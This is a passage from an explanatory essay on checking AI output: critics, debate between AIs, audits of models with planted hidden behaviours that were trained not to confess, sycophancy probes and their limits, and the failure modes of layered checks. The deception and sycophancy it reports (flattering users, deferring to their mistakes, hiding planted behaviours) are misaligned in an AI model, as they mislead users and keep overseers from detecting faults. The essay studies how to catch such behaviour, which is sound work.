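These results are encouraging for errors that someone can point to, but the researchers deliberately left out harder questions, such as whether a paper is important. A critic that is good at finding wrong percentages may be no help in deciding whether a speech is moving, and a user can't look anything up to check its opinion.

In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides who is right. The person shouldn't need to check everything, because each AI has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. For example, if one AI says that a summary overstates a drug trial, it can quote the sentence saying the trial lasted only 26 weeks. The person then has to read one paragraph instead of the whole paper. It's harder to see how debate would settle whether someone should leave a job, since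 no single sentence would decide it and the more persuasive AI might win.

### Auditing the model instead of its answers

Auditors question a model to find habits that single answers don't reveal, and researchers test auditors by planting a habit for them to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

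The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. It reliably found the models that flattered users, because flattery shows up in ordinary answers, but it identified models that deferred to users' mistakes in only 17 of 64 attempts. This rose to 41 of 64 when the investigator could read summaries of conversations from Petri, a tool that tests a model in many different scenarios. However, the investigator's overall success rate fell slightly with these summaries.

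The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. It had another model write openings for various texts, which the target model then continued outside its usual chat format. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four human teams found a planted objective.

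A real audit would probably be harder. A developer who receives ten guesses about a commercial model doesn't know which is right, or whether the model has a hidden behaviour at all. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

Developers can also check for sycophancy inside a model with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes given one sycophantic and one candid example ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

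Those probes worked best on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on factual questions and tested it on opinions, or the reverse, its score fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in a Gemma model but by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that probes were only 55 to 68% accurate when a reasoning model had just finished reading the prompt, so a developer who checked only then would miss many cases. The probes were 8 to 18 points more accurate at the point in its reasoning where the model turned sycophantic.

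Training a probe also requires correctly labelled examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its probes on candid answers that included honest agreement with users who were right. Without such examples, a probe may learn to detect agreement of any kind. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) avoids this problem by studying only cases where a model abandons a correct answer. Neither approach works directly for praise of a poem, because nobody can say for certain which praise is honest. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal workings, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

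### Three objections to breaking the problem up

Most of these methods replace a hard question with several easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this is enough. They're writing about AI safety research, but their objections also apply to ordinary work.

Some of the smaller questions still need judgement. A reviewer can trace a claim to a drug trial, but must then decide whether the results of a trial in young people apply to people their parents' age. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. This is clearly true of the face cream advertisement, but less clearly true of advice about a marriage, where the facts may be easy to check and most of the difficulty is in deciding how much each one matters.

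Different checks may also tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a summary goes through five checks, each of which misses 20% of flaws. If the checks are independent, about one flaw in 3,000 gets past all five (0.2⁵). But if all five always miss the same 5% of flaws, at least one in 20 gets through. After about three checks, more of the same kind would catch almost nothing new.

Finally, success on easier tasks may not carry over to harder ones. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might not be able to design a good new one. The probes that worked on facts but much less well on opinions are a small example. So a developer can't assume a critic that finds wrong dates will also notice bad advice.

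These objections are strongest where one missed error could be catastrophic, which is the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. A charity checking its newsletter doesn't need that much certainty, and catching half of the false claims is much better than catching none. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. For example, doctors could mark the errors in a set of medical summaries, and researchers could test whether an AI critic helps people without medical training find the same errors.

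### Matching the check to the work

| Work | Where to start | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Trace each claim to the source, then look for the source's main findings in the summary | Close to the time it takes to read the source | A misleading emphasis |
| Advertising copy | Ask for evidence of each factual claim, and compare the slogan with competitors' | A few minutes per claim, or more if someone has to run a test | Copy that is true and original but dull |
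| Personal advice | Tell the other person's side in a new conversation, check the facts and write down a prediction | A few minutes now, and weeks or months of waiting | The same bad judgement in both conversations |
| Concept art | Compare the picture with the brief, show it to whoever has to build it and lay out many pictures side by side | Some of the builder's time | A skew that nobody thought to look for |

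Checking would help most with summaries, because almost everything in them can be compared with a source. A company that produces hundreds of summaries a week could trace every claim in a random sample back to its source, and plant errors in a few copies to see how many its reviewers catch.

Personal advice is the hardest to check, and the person who receives it usually has no colleague to review it. Developers are better placed to check it because they can compare a model's verdicts across thousands of retold quarrels, test it for deference to users and ask willing users how things turned out. For copy and art, a panel can help choose between versions that have passed the factual checks, but if its members still disagree, the client may as well pick a favourite.
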